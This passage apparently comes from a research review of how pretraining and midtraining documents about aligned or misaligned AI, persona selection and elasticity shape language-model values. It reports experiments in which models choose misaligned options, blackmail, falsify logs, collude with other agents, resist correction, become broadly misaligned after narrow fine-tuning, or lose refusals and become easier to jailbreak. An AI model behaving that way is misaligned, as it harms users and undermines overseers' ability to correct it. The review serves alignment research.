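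Two models received the misaligned documents only at the end of training, one during midtraining and the other in an extra billion tokens afterwards, half of which were synthetic. They chose the misaligned option in 67% and 74% of the dilemmas with matching documents, respectively, and in 60% and 68% of the others. Confusion cannot explain these results, so they are much better evidence that descriptions of misaligned AI can make a base model behave that way.

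The results also suggest that the fourth premise needs qualifying. A behavior's overall frequency in the training data seems to matter less than its frequency in text about situations like the one in the prompt. The aligned documents made up about 1% of the training tokens, while the filter flagged roughly 9% of documents as being about AI, yet the aligned documents largely determined the model's choices.

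### What remained after post-training

The researchers then gave every model the same post-training, taken mostly from Olmo 3. The models trained on about 2.15 million example conversations and then went through preference training. Both stages included safety examples, and neither used reinforcement learning. The table shows misaligned choices on the dilemmas with matching documents. The last column gives the results when the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

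| Documents added to unfiltered data | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Misaligned, after midtraining | 74% | 46% | 43% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Aligned, after midtraining | 1% | 15% | 9% |

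With the prompt, the model trained on aligned documents throughout still made misaligned choices far less often than the unfiltered model (9% against 34%). Filtering without added documents lowered the rate only to 28%.

Late insertion worked nearly as well. The model that read the aligned documents after midtraining ended at the same 9%, although it read only about 500 million synthetic tokens, less than a tenth as many. This makes the method far cheaper to try, because developers can apply it to an existing base model instead of pretraining a new one. (The next section discusses when developers should introduce a persona.)

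Without the prompt, post-training made all three models trained on aligned documents somewhat worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a difference in subject matter. Their documents are about AI deception and power-seeking, while the safety examples in post-training are mostly about toxic language and requests for dangerous help.

Oddly, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout ended with a lower rate of misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, at 21% with the prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest an explanation similar to the contrast argument, that training on descriptions of misconduct made it easier for post-training to target. But the two models trained on misaligned documents late ended with much higher rates than the unfiltered model after the same post-training. The experiment changed both the timing and the number of documents, so either the early exposure or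 the much larger number may account for the difference. The model trained on misaligned documents throughout also showed a sharp drop in misaligned choices near the start of midtraining, while the share of misaligned documents stayed the same, and the researchers have no explanation for the drop.

Average accuracy on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 45% when aligned documents were added throughout training, and to 47% when they were added only late in training. On a test of physical common sense, accuracy fell from 66% to 55% when they were added throughout. Training each model took about 20,000 GPU hours and cost roughly $35,000, so the researchers trained one of each and could not measure how much such scores vary by chance.

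With the same prompt, two ordinary models with about 7 billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, chose the misaligned option 8% and 13% of the time, so developers can reach similar scores without these documents. Tice and colleagues found a bias that their particular post-training failed to remove, but this does not show a limit on what post-training can do.

Training on the aligned documents also did not protect a model against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad conduct makes a model misbehave broadly. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless extreme-sports advice, and all four became broadly misaligned. For example, when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship".

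*Alignment midtraining for animals* recounts an Anthropic experiment that had more success with documents on a narrower subject. A model that learned to cheat on its training tasks had also become misaligned in other ways. Documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and bad character eliminated the wider misconduct. What a model has read about the meaning of an act may therefore affect how much other misconduct follows from learning it, even if general descriptions of good AI do not prevent that misconduct.

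### OpenAI's test on a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of the same idea with a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model. They trained one on about 230,000 aligned documents from the collection published by Tice and colleagues, another on the same number of misaligned documents, and the third on neither. Each set of documents contained about 340 million tokens.

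All three versions then went through imitation and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so it would not hide or amplify the documents' effect. Afterwards, the versions were about equally capable, and they reasoned before answering each test.

On the two-choice dilemmas, the model trained with aligned documents scored best and the one trained with misaligned documents scored worst, as expected. The gap was smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models scored much better than those in the original study, so there was less room for a difference.

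The order did not hold in seven chat tests, which covered topics including compliance with OpenAI's published rules and deception in contexts from real ChatGPT conversations. The versions trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on five of the tests. The version trained on aligned documents did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both scored at least as well on every test as the version trained with no such documents.

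In agent tasks, the models had chances to falsify logs, collude with other agents or cheat on programming problems that were impossible to solve honestly. The aligned documents led to the best scores on some of these tasks and the worst on another. On average, the three versions did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that documents about misalignment might help later training just by making alignment failures more salient to the model, regardless of how the AI in them acts. This would fit Tice and colleagues' finding that early misaligned documents led to fewer misaligned choices after post-training. But the documents might also have taught the models to recognize tests, in which case their better scores may not reflect better values.

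### Why the two studies differ

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, new | Similar to o4-mini |
| Synthetic text | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 500 million late | 340 million tokens, late |
| Ordinary text mixed in | Yes | No |
| Later training | Imitation and preference training, with safety examples | Imitation and reinforcement learning, without safety examples |
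| Reasoning before the answer | No | Yes |
| Main tests of alignment | Two-choice dilemmas | The same dilemmas, chat tests and agent tasks |

The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement. Both studies used the dilemmas, and the aligned documents helped on them each time. Even the held-out dilemmas closely resemble the documents, because both concern an AI facing the kinds of temptation that safety researchers write about. The personality test was Tice and colleagues' main test of something less like the documents, and post-training removed most of the documents' effect on it. Their results therefore don't conflict with the finding that the effect fades on chat and agent tests.

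The amount of text is a less convincing explanation, because 500 million tokens late in training were enough to produce a large effect in the smaller models. However, OpenAI's researchers say 340 million tokens may have been too few for their models.

Reinforcement learning may also have weakened the effect. Baines and colleagues tested this in their trading company scenario with a 26-billion-parameter model. When the model was trained to imitate the ambiguous example decisions, documents about the charter raised its rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points. When it learned the same task by reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the documents raised the rate by only 8 points, and the model mostly chose profit with or without them. When it learned with written reasoning, it sometimes quoted charter phrases that appeared only in the documents and then chose the profitable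 ship, so it had retained their content but didn't act on it.

### Conflicting examples and missing demonstrations

Baines and colleagues also found that a few later examples can outweigh a large amount of earlier text. They repeated the experiment with the 110-billion-parameter model but replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous decisions (2%) with decisions that put profit above the charter. Although the model had been trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, its rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. The reverse experiment lowered the rate of profitable choices from 92% to 46%.

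In conversation, the model explained and endorsed the charter about as readily as the one without the conflicting examples, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change. Researchers who measure adherence to a constitution by asking questions could miss a similar change.

The result is less dramatic than these numbers make it look, because the ambiguous decisions gave the model no information about which motive was right, and all 164 informative examples favored profit. An invented shipping charter is also a less established value than honesty, which appears throughout ordinary text. Still, real post-training data probably contains many examples that conflict slightly with the developer's intentions. Rewards create such examples when a model can get a better score by flattering a user.

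The documents also had a limited effect on how often models followed rules that later training never demonstrated. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that clearly followed five of the charter's seven rules, then tested the other two. The 110-billion-parameter model followed the missing rules 53% of the time if it had earlier been trained on documents about the charter, and 19% if it hadn't. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the rates were 37% and 26%. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents that showed a model applying the two rules with general descriptions of AI that follows them.

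The assistant in the earlier example, which never reports fraud, might become more likely to do so if its training text included documents about AI systems that report it. But these results suggest that the effect could be modest if the documents only praise transparency and no example in later training shows an assistant reporting fraud.

### Constitutions and stories

Anthropic's experiments had better results. According to Kutasov and colleagues' diagnosis, described at the start of the report, Claude 4 models fell back on the picture of AI they had learned in pretraining when safety training had not covered a situation. To test this, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories in which an AI acts in line with Anthropic's constitution, then gave it the usual chat training. The stories significantly reduced misconduct in the tests, even though they weren't about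 blackmail or the tests' other temptations.

Training on a larger mixture of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Some of the stories portray characters with good "mental health", who set boundaries and stay calm in difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although many of the stories described only ordinary difficult conversations.

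Tice and colleagues rewrote classic novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, to include a steadfast AI companion, but this reduced misaligned choices much less than their documents about specific dilemmas did. They suspect that such stories spend too many words on plot and scenery, or that small models cannot generalize from a kind companion to a high-stakes decision. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because its models were more capable and the stories narrated the character's reasons. The test may also have contributed, since Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude took the blackmail scenario for the opening of a dramatic story, which stories about AI may resemble more than their subject suggests.

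OpenAI's results offer some support for this. The blackmail scenario was its only chat test in which training on the aligned documents gave clearly better results than training on the misaligned ones.

Anthropic's researchers found that models learned facts about Claude's values better from documents than from the same documents converted into questions and answers. They think this is because models gain most of their knowledge from documents, while a chat answer full of unfamiliar facts might teach a model that the assistant makes things up. Models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to give better answers to open questions and to blackmail less. But the models still answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, so they had not fully identified with the character in the documents.

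Kutasov and colleagues also compared example conversations. Training on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resists temptations very similar to the test lowered misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in these conversations also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked equally well. It also led to better results on a broader automated audit than the near-copies of the test did. The researchers had Claude revise each answer in this set to fit the constitution, and without that step misconduct was 19%. These are example answers rather than descriptions of AI, but like the stories, they suggest that explaining why an action is right carries over better than showing the action alone.

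The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, which seems to contradict OpenAI's result, but the two studies rewarded different things. Kutasov and colleagues chose training tasks that target harmlessness, and even the model without the documents improved. OpenAI rewarded correct answers in mathematics, programming and reasoning. A good alignment prior may well keep its effect when training rewards good conduct but lose it when the rewards are unrelated to conduct.

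Anthropic has used these methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5, which never took the misaligned action in this set of tests. This result doesn't show how much the documents contributed, because Anthropic also changed its example answers and reinforcement learning. The researchers also have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale.

Later work at Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its conduct only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, and is doing its current work partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to tell from their words why they behaved well on a test.

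## Whether values can be added after pretraining

The argument's third premise is that later training cannot instill values if the behavior that expresses them is absent from the pretraining data. Minder and colleagues state one of the strongest versions of this premise, concluding that developers can use post-training to choose the assistant's character, but that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". They see their results as support for the persona selection model, a theory that makes weaker claims than theirs.

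### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a language model to an author. To predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument, the model has to represent what each speaker wants and believes, so pretraining teaches it a large cast of characters. The Assistant is the character whose lines the model writes when a user talks to it. The theory has four parts:

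1. Pretraining teaches the model a distribution over personas, including many guesses about what the Assistant is like.
2. Post-training treats each example as evidence. Personas that would have given that answer gain weight, and the others lose it.
3. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt can shift it further.
4. The Assistant's traits are a key determinant of how the finished system behaves.

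The second part has the form of Bayes' rule:

P(persona | examples) ∝ P(persona) × P(examples | persona)

Taken literally, this formula implies a hard limit, because a persona with a prior probability of zero stays at zero however many examples developers supply. Marks and colleagues don't claim such a limit in *The Persona Selection Model*, and they accept that post-training can teach new abilities, such as the syntax for Anthropic's tools, which no character in the pretraining data knew. They also don't claim that the Assistant is one consistent character, that the model always stays in character or plays the part well, or that the Assistant character accounts for everything the system does.

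Marks and colleagues assume in their advice to developers that new characters are possible. A good AI assistant may need traits that are rare in fiction, such as comfort with being switched off or working with many copies of itself. They suggest writing text about such an assistant and adding it to pretraining or to a separate midtraining stage, so their theory doesn't require developers to start from pretraining.

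### Emergent misalignment

Much of the evidence for the theory comes from surprising ways training generalizes. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. In unrelated conversations, the model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and Tice and colleagues also found it in their models. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, claiming for example that the United States has 38 states.

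According to the theory, these results occur because training on an answer raises the probability the model gives to the sort of person who would write it. Suppose a base model gives a probability of 98% to a careful Assistant who leaves a security hole in 1% of programs, and 2% to a saboteur who does so in half of them. By Bayes' rule, one insecure program raises the saboteur's probability to 51%, and a second raises it to 98%. The saboteur would also lie and make threats, so the model starts doing those things too.

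If the user had explicitly asked for insecure code, both characters would have complied, so the example would not show which one was answering. Experiments support this. When researchers add such a request to the training prompts, the model learns from the same code without becoming broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

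Emergent misalignment shows that post-training on a narrow set of examples can change a model's values broadly. But the character the model takes on, a saboteur, already appears in pretraining data, so the result doesn't show whether post-training could do the same with a character absent from that data.

### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers have also found that models use the same internal representations for the Assistant as for other characters. Wang and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o and found a feature (a pattern of activity that represents a concept) that controls much of the misalignment. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the feature and better when they suppressed it. The feature is also active when the model processes pretraining documents that quote morally questionable characters. Lu and colleagues found a direction in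 the activations that marks a model's identity as an assistant. It is already present in the base model, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals.

Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be lopsided, because features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates. In one comparison, the features created by post-training were under 1% of the total. Such features often concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions. Since refusal is one of the main things developers try to add, even a few new features could matter a lot for values.

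Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the theory is and describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it has alien goals and plays the Assistant only when that serves them. In between, post-training might build a simple mechanism for switching between personas. For example, a model trained to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics could learn to play a character who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020, in which case the system misleads users even though none of its characters is lying.

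One experiment by Marks and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training only selects a character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tossed a coin to decide between a harmless probability puzzle and a request for help poisoning a city. The model had to continue the user's text, not reply to it. It wrote the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Marks and colleagues note that the Assistant's traits may simply have leaked into other text. But across many versions of this test, the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability, so post-training had produced a preference that appeared even where the Assistant wasn't speaking.

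*The Persona Selection Model* also points out that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior from scratch, as it did in programs that mastered Go without seeing any human games. More post-training could therefore make models less like characters. The paper reports no sign of this during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but lists it as an open question.

### Persona directions in early pretraining

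If post-training selects from existing characters, their traits should be visible inside the model before post-training begins. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor) in 17 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Their method has three steps:

1. Describe a character with the trait, such as an Alex who intends to cause harm, and have the checkpoint write what Alex would do in various situations. Do the same for an Alex with the opposite trait.
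2. Keep the coherent passages that show the intended trait. The persona direction is the average activation for one Alex minus the average for the other.
3. Add a scaled copy of this direction to a model's activations while it writes, and have another model score how much more of the trait appears.

Usable directions first appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. They may exist earlier, because the method only works once a model can write coherently. The direction for evil reached its full effect almost immediately, while the one for humor still barely worked at the end of pretraining.

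Directions from early checkpoints also worked on the finished assistant, after imitation training, preference training and reinforcement learning. They were still rough. The earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final base model's directions, where unrelated directions would be close to 0. Imitation training reduced the effect of only the impoliteness direction, and preference training did the most to reduce the effects of the evil and sycophancy directions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed.

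Most results were similar in Apertus, another open model, but directions for evil taken from before the 13-trillion-token point in pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

The study shows that post-training leaves early representations of traits in place and can reuse them. It is weaker evidence that post-training cannot add a trait, because all four traits are common online and the study included none that was missing from the data. An assistant that never insults anyone can still contain a direction for insults, so finding a direction doesn't show how much it affects ordinary behavior.

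### A persona from the first token

Minder and colleagues tested the effect of timing directly by writing the desired persona into the pretraining data. They selected every document that their classifier labeled harmful and an equal amount of harmless text, together about 10% of all documents. For each document, another model wrote a short first-person reflection that judged the text so far against a constitution of 35 articles. If a memo told staff to hide losses from an auditor, for instance, the reflection might contain an objection that cites an article on honesty.

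The researchers inserted each reflection at a random point in its document, after the same marker that later introduces the assistant's replies in a chat. The model could not use the reflection when predicting the rest of the document, so it learned to predict ordinary text as usual. Reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up only 0.55% of the training text, but writing them took about 13,000 GPU hours, roughly twice as many as pretraining one of the larger models.

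They trained five variants at each of two sizes, 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens.

| Variant | Harmful documents | Reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Included | None |
| Filtered | Shown, but not as text to predict | None |
| Early | Included | Throughout pretraining |
| Late | Included | Only in the last stage of pretraining |
| Early and late | Included | Throughout, then again in the last stage |

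In post-training, all five models then learned to imitate the same 300,000 short conversations, about 10% of which concerned safety. A model with access to the constitution had written the answers, which expressed the desired persona and cited articles from it.

### Early and late insertion compared

The test of constitution following has 678 questions about everyday situations, each with four defensible actions, only one of which fits the constitution. In one question, a town wants more households to join its composting program. The correct action is to publish the real figures and let people decide. Telling residents not to be the only household on the block that doesn't compost breaks the constitution's article against manipulation. At the larger size, the early model chose correctly 66.7% of the time and the ordinary model 55.2%, while late insertion made little difference.

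The researchers also used dilemmas in which at least one action is risky, such as hiding fabricated trial results. The table shows how many percentage points better the early model did on these dilemmas and on the hardest third of the constitution questions.

| Advantage of the early model | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, over the late model | about 4 | 19 |
| Dilemmas, over the ordinary model | about 2 | 18 |
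| Hard constitution questions, over the late model | about 7 | 14 |
| Hard constitution questions, over the ordinary model | about 6 | 18 |

In the ranking of 16 values, the two larger models with early reflections put truthfulness and justice first, while the other three models put learning and creativity first.

The ordinary model did best in one category of dilemma, corrigibility, which tests whether an AI accepts human attempts to change its behavior or goals. A model with firmer principles might be more likely to resist such attempts, although Minder and colleagues don't offer this explanation. Developers who want an assistant to accept correction would need to test for it separately.

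Timing mattered less for refusals. All three variants with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than the ordinary and filtered models, and the late model did at least as well as the early one. In an earlier report, which used the smaller models and five tests instead of eight, Minder and colleagues found late insertion less effective than early insertion. The ranking on jailbreaks may therefore depend on which tests are used.

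Filtering achieved little by comparison. In the earlier report, the filtered model was no safer than the ordinary one and perhaps slightly less safe. At the larger size, the filtered model had much the same priorities as the ordinary one.

In further tests on the smaller models, reflections on only harmful or only harmless documents worked less well than reflections on both. When the model read the harmful documents without learning to predict them, most of the gain in constitution following disappeared, which gives some support to the contrast argument. Third-person reflections also brought almost no gain in constitution following, so the benefit seems to depend on the character speaking for itself. However, scores at this size ranged only from 26% to 37%, and guessing gives 25%.

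### What post-training contributed

Before post-training, the larger early and ordinary models scored similarly. They got 52.1% and 49.3% on constitution questions, a difference that could be chance, and were only 2.8 points apart on dilemmas. After post-training, the gap on dilemmas was 18.2 points. Reflections in pretraining had little visible effect until post-training connected them to the assistant, a step that Minder and colleagues call persona binding.

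Binding depended on whether the example answers were written to fit the persona. When the post-training was repeated with the same prompts but the original answers, most of the early model's advantage on dilemmas disappeared. For the model with both early and late reflections, jailbreaks succeeded 12% of the time with the matching answers and 39% with the original ones.

They also tested whether an assistant could acquire a value from pretraining alone. They removed every post-training example that cited a particular article, then asked questions that called for it. Across five articles, the early model still cited the missing one at 21% of its normal rate, while the ordinary model never did. This shows that material from pretraining can carry over to an assistant without post-training examples. But the ordinary model had never seen those articles, so it couldn't have cited them by number.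 It might still have acted on the same values without citing the articles.

The researchers then tested two changes separately on the finished models: weakening the internal mechanism behind refusals and changing the format of the conversation. Each change made every model much easier to jailbreak, especially those with reflections. The models with early reflections still did best on constitution questions and dilemmas.

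A similar difference appeared after further training on 60,000 chemistry lessons. Every model's scores on constitution questions and dilemmas fell, but the models with early reflections still scored higher. Refusals deteriorated more than these scores did. The success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2% and restored most of what the models had lost on the other measures.

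### Whether the conclusion follows

Minder and colleagues' best evidence is the late model, which did no better on dilemmas than the ordinary model, even though it had the same reflections and post-training as the early model. Raising the share of safety examples in post-training to 60% didn't help the ordinary or late models catch up with the early one.

Even so, the ordinary model had already seen these values in pretraining, because web text contains many examples of people being truthful and fair. It lacked text in which a speaker introduced by the assistant's marker expressed them. The experiment therefore tests how strongly a model connects familiar values with its own role, which is a question about bias. It doesn't show that post-training cannot install values that pretraining left out. Testing for such a hard limit would require a value that is missing from the data and a serious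 attempt to teach it afterwards.

Baines and colleagues' invented shipping charter comes closer to such a test. The charter could not have appeared in ordinary pretraining data, yet later training on documents about it led their largest model to follow it in most cases. The charter was made of familiar concepts, such as rules and ships, and the same may be true of most values that developers want to add.

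The later training in Minder and colleagues' experiment was also limited. It included no preference training or reinforcement learning, and the example answers contained about 76 million tokens, compared with 2.7 billion tokens of reflections. The extra safety examples dealt with harmful requests, so it isn't surprising that they had little effect on dilemmas about an AI's own conduct. In Anthropic's experiments, by contrast, example conversations in which an assistant reasoned about its values greatly reduced misconduct. The matching answers also improved even the ordinary model on all three measures, so post-training alone had some effect on its choices.

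The early and late models differed in more than the timing of insertion. In the late model, a stage of only reflections replaced the ordinary end of pretraining. That stage took almost three times as many steps, and the size of each update shrank towards zero. Some of the 19-point gap could come from these differences. Minder and colleagues trained each variant once, and their error margins don't include variation between training runs. Their finding that the advantage grows with scale is based on two model sizes, which differed in both parameters and data.

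A 3-billion-parameter model may also be a poor guide to what larger ones can learn. Gemma 4, an open model from Google with 26 billion parameters, answered 92.9% of a sample of the constitution questions correctly without seeing the constitution. Its pretraining data presumably contained no reflections of this kind, so the result suggests that a model can reach the correct answers without the new method, though it doesn't show which stage of training made this possible.

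The scoring is another reason for caution, because it measures a preference at a single token. The small models chose whichever option came first about 95% of the time. To remove this effect of position, the researchers showed each constitution question in four orders and summed the log-probabilities the model gave each option. When the models wrote freely, they often hedged or refused to choose. A single-token preference may not carry over to an agent that has to notice a problem and act on it over many steps.

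The experiment is better evidence that pretraining data biases a model's later values, and possibly that it increases the post-training needed to add some values, than that it makes any values impossible to add. With modest post-training, a small model's choices depended heavily on whether its training had included the assistant's values from the start. It is unknown how much more post-training would be needed to get the same result without early reflections.

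### Whether timing explains OpenAI's result

OpenAI added documents about well-behaved AI only after pretraining and found no consistent benefit on realistic tests. Its researchers suggest that adding them earlier might have a more lasting effect, which fits the finding that reflections added late did not improve choices in dilemmas.

Timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because adding documents late has worked in other studies. In Tice and colleagues' study, documents added after midtraining were nearly as effective as documents present throughout, and Anthropic found that the benefits of documents it added late lasted through reinforcement learning.

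Another explanation is a lack of persona binding, since OpenAI's post-training contained nothing to connect the assistant to the AI characters in the documents. Minder and colleagues' early model lost most of its advantage on dilemmas when the example answers didn't match its persona, so early insertion might have failed at OpenAI too.

Reinforcement learning may also have mattered more than the documents. OpenAI reports that alignment scores rose during reinforcement learning on every chat test except the blackmail scenario, although none of this training concerned safety. It also reports that reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents on the realistic tests. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the timing of the documents independently of the type of post-training, and include reinforcement learning. Minder and colleagues did not include it,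 and they list whether persona binding survives reinforcement learning as an open problem.

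## Whether models drift back to their pretraining behavior

A developer who trains a model to hold a value also needs the model to keep it through later training, such as when customers fine-tune the model on their own documents or the developer adds new skills. Even if post-training can instill a value, the value may not last if the model tends to return to what it learned in pretraining.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, named the tendency to drift back to pretraining behavior elasticity. They use "resistance" to mean that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behavior, and "rebound" to mean that an aligned model moves back quickly when someone trains it in the opposite direction. The more alignment training the model has had, the faster it rebounds.

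### A model as a compressor

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program for compressing text. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The total over the data is the pretraining loss in different units, so a model that predicts its data well also compresses it well.

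Suppose a model trains on a large pretraining set D₁ and a small alignment set D₂, with average losses per token of L₁ and L₂. The size of the compressed data is proportional to

|D₁| · L₁ + |D₂| · L₂

A fully trained model is at the minimum of this sum, where a small change to the model leaves the sum almost the same. Any small disturbance therefore satisfies

|D₁| · ΔL₁ ≈ −|D₂| · ΔL₂

The main relation in Ji and colleagues' theorem is that the loss on each dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the weaker spring, which represents the smaller dataset, stretches further.

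With 5 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 500 million of alignment data, the ratio is 10,000. Further training that changes the loss on the pretraining data by 0.00001 then changes the loss on the alignment data by about 0.1, ignoring constants. A 0.1 rise in loss cuts the typical probability of the correct token by about 10%.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires three datasets (pretraining, alignment and disturbing data) that don't overlap and are statistically independent. The response probabilities in all three must follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. The disturbing set must be much smaller than the alignment set, which must be much smaller than the pretraining set. Ji and colleagues name the assumed distribution as the theory's main limitation.

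Independence is also doubtful, since web text already contains plenty of polite refusals and honest answers.

A more important assumption is that the model is trained on all the data at once, with each dataset counting in proportion to its size. The alignment data in the example would count for one part in 10,000, so the model would hardly be aligned in the first place. In practice, alignment training comes last, and its influence is far greater than its share of the tokens.

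Another problem is the theorem's claim that a disturbance makes the model worse on both datasets. At the minimum, a small disturbance that makes the model worse on one dataset must make it better on the other, which is why the equation above has a minus sign. The size of a dataset can explain why the model's fit to it is sensitive, but whether that fit gets better or worse depends on what the new data contains.

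### Experiments on resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved a copy after each third of the training. They then trained later copies on answers written by earlier ones, which undoes some of the alignment. They also trained earlier copies on answers written by later ones, which adds to it. Training loss was lower for undoing alignment than for adding to it in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 (0.1719 against 0.1721) and 0.0961 (0.2268 against 0.3229). This is consistent with resistance, but the two directions used different answers, and the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict.

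To test for rebound, the researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The examples were favorable and unfavorable film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe replies in the other. Models trained on more positive examples had better scores before the negative training, but their scores worsened faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models being close to their pretraining behavior again. The faster decline may have another explanation: a model trained on 10,000 favorable reviews has also learned how to write reviews, so the negative examples have to change only the opinion.

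The early decline was steeper in larger models (Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in copies of TinyLlama saved later in pretraining (at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). The order of the two stages made little difference, since models trained first on negative reviews and then on positive ones also rebounded.

### Ordinary forgetting as a rival explanation

Neural networks commonly lose older skills when they train on new data, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Alignment training usually comes late and uses little data, so ordinary forgetting might be enough to make it fragile, without any special pull toward pretraining. If there is such a pull, further training should move a model toward its base model's behavior whatever the new data contains, whereas ordinary forgetting should move it toward the new data.

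*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning eight chat models on harmless data to produce 138 new versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. In the main runs, 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, raised compliance by a median of 22 points, while the same number of grade-school mathematics problems usually changed it by only a few points. In one model, however, the mathematics problems raised it by 23 to 35 points. A theory based only on the amount of data doesn't predict the difference between the two datasets.

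The fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers trained a probe on each original model to separate the two, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer begins, it kept a median of only 38% of its original separation in the versions with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in the others. So fine-tuning had weakened the link between recognizing harm and refusing. This may explain why refusals were so easy to restore in Minder and colleagues' experiment. It doesn't rule out elasticity, because a base model may also recognize harmful requests without refusing them.

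Fine-tuning can also move a model away from its pretraining behavior. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), models trained only on a small new dataset drifted from the base model and forgot part of the pretraining data. The paper's remedy is to mix some pretraining data into the fine-tuning data, a method known as replay. This would hardly be necessary if models returned to their pretraining behavior on their own.

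Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive rebound from the fine-tuning update itself. Each step raises the probability of the target tokens and lowers the model's current predictions, so whatever the model already favors has the most to lose. Let S be the probability of an aligned response. In the simplest case, with one-token responses that don't affect each other, the change in S is proportional to

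S(1 − S) × (drive + rebound)

The drive measures how much the new data favors aligned over misaligned responses. The rebound is

−S · A + (1 − S) · B

where A and B measure how narrow the aligned and misaligned responses are. Each is the sum of the squared probabilities within its group, which is 1 if the model always uses the same response and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten. If the new data has nothing to do with alignment, the drive is about zero and only the rebound remains.

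| Model before further training | S | A | B | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, one stock refusal | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.89 |
| Aligned, ten different refusals | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.08 |
| Misaligned, ten different refusals | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.08 |

The model with a stock refusal rebounds about eleven times as strongly as the model with varied refusals, and the misaligned model moves back toward alignment. The formula has no term for pretraining.

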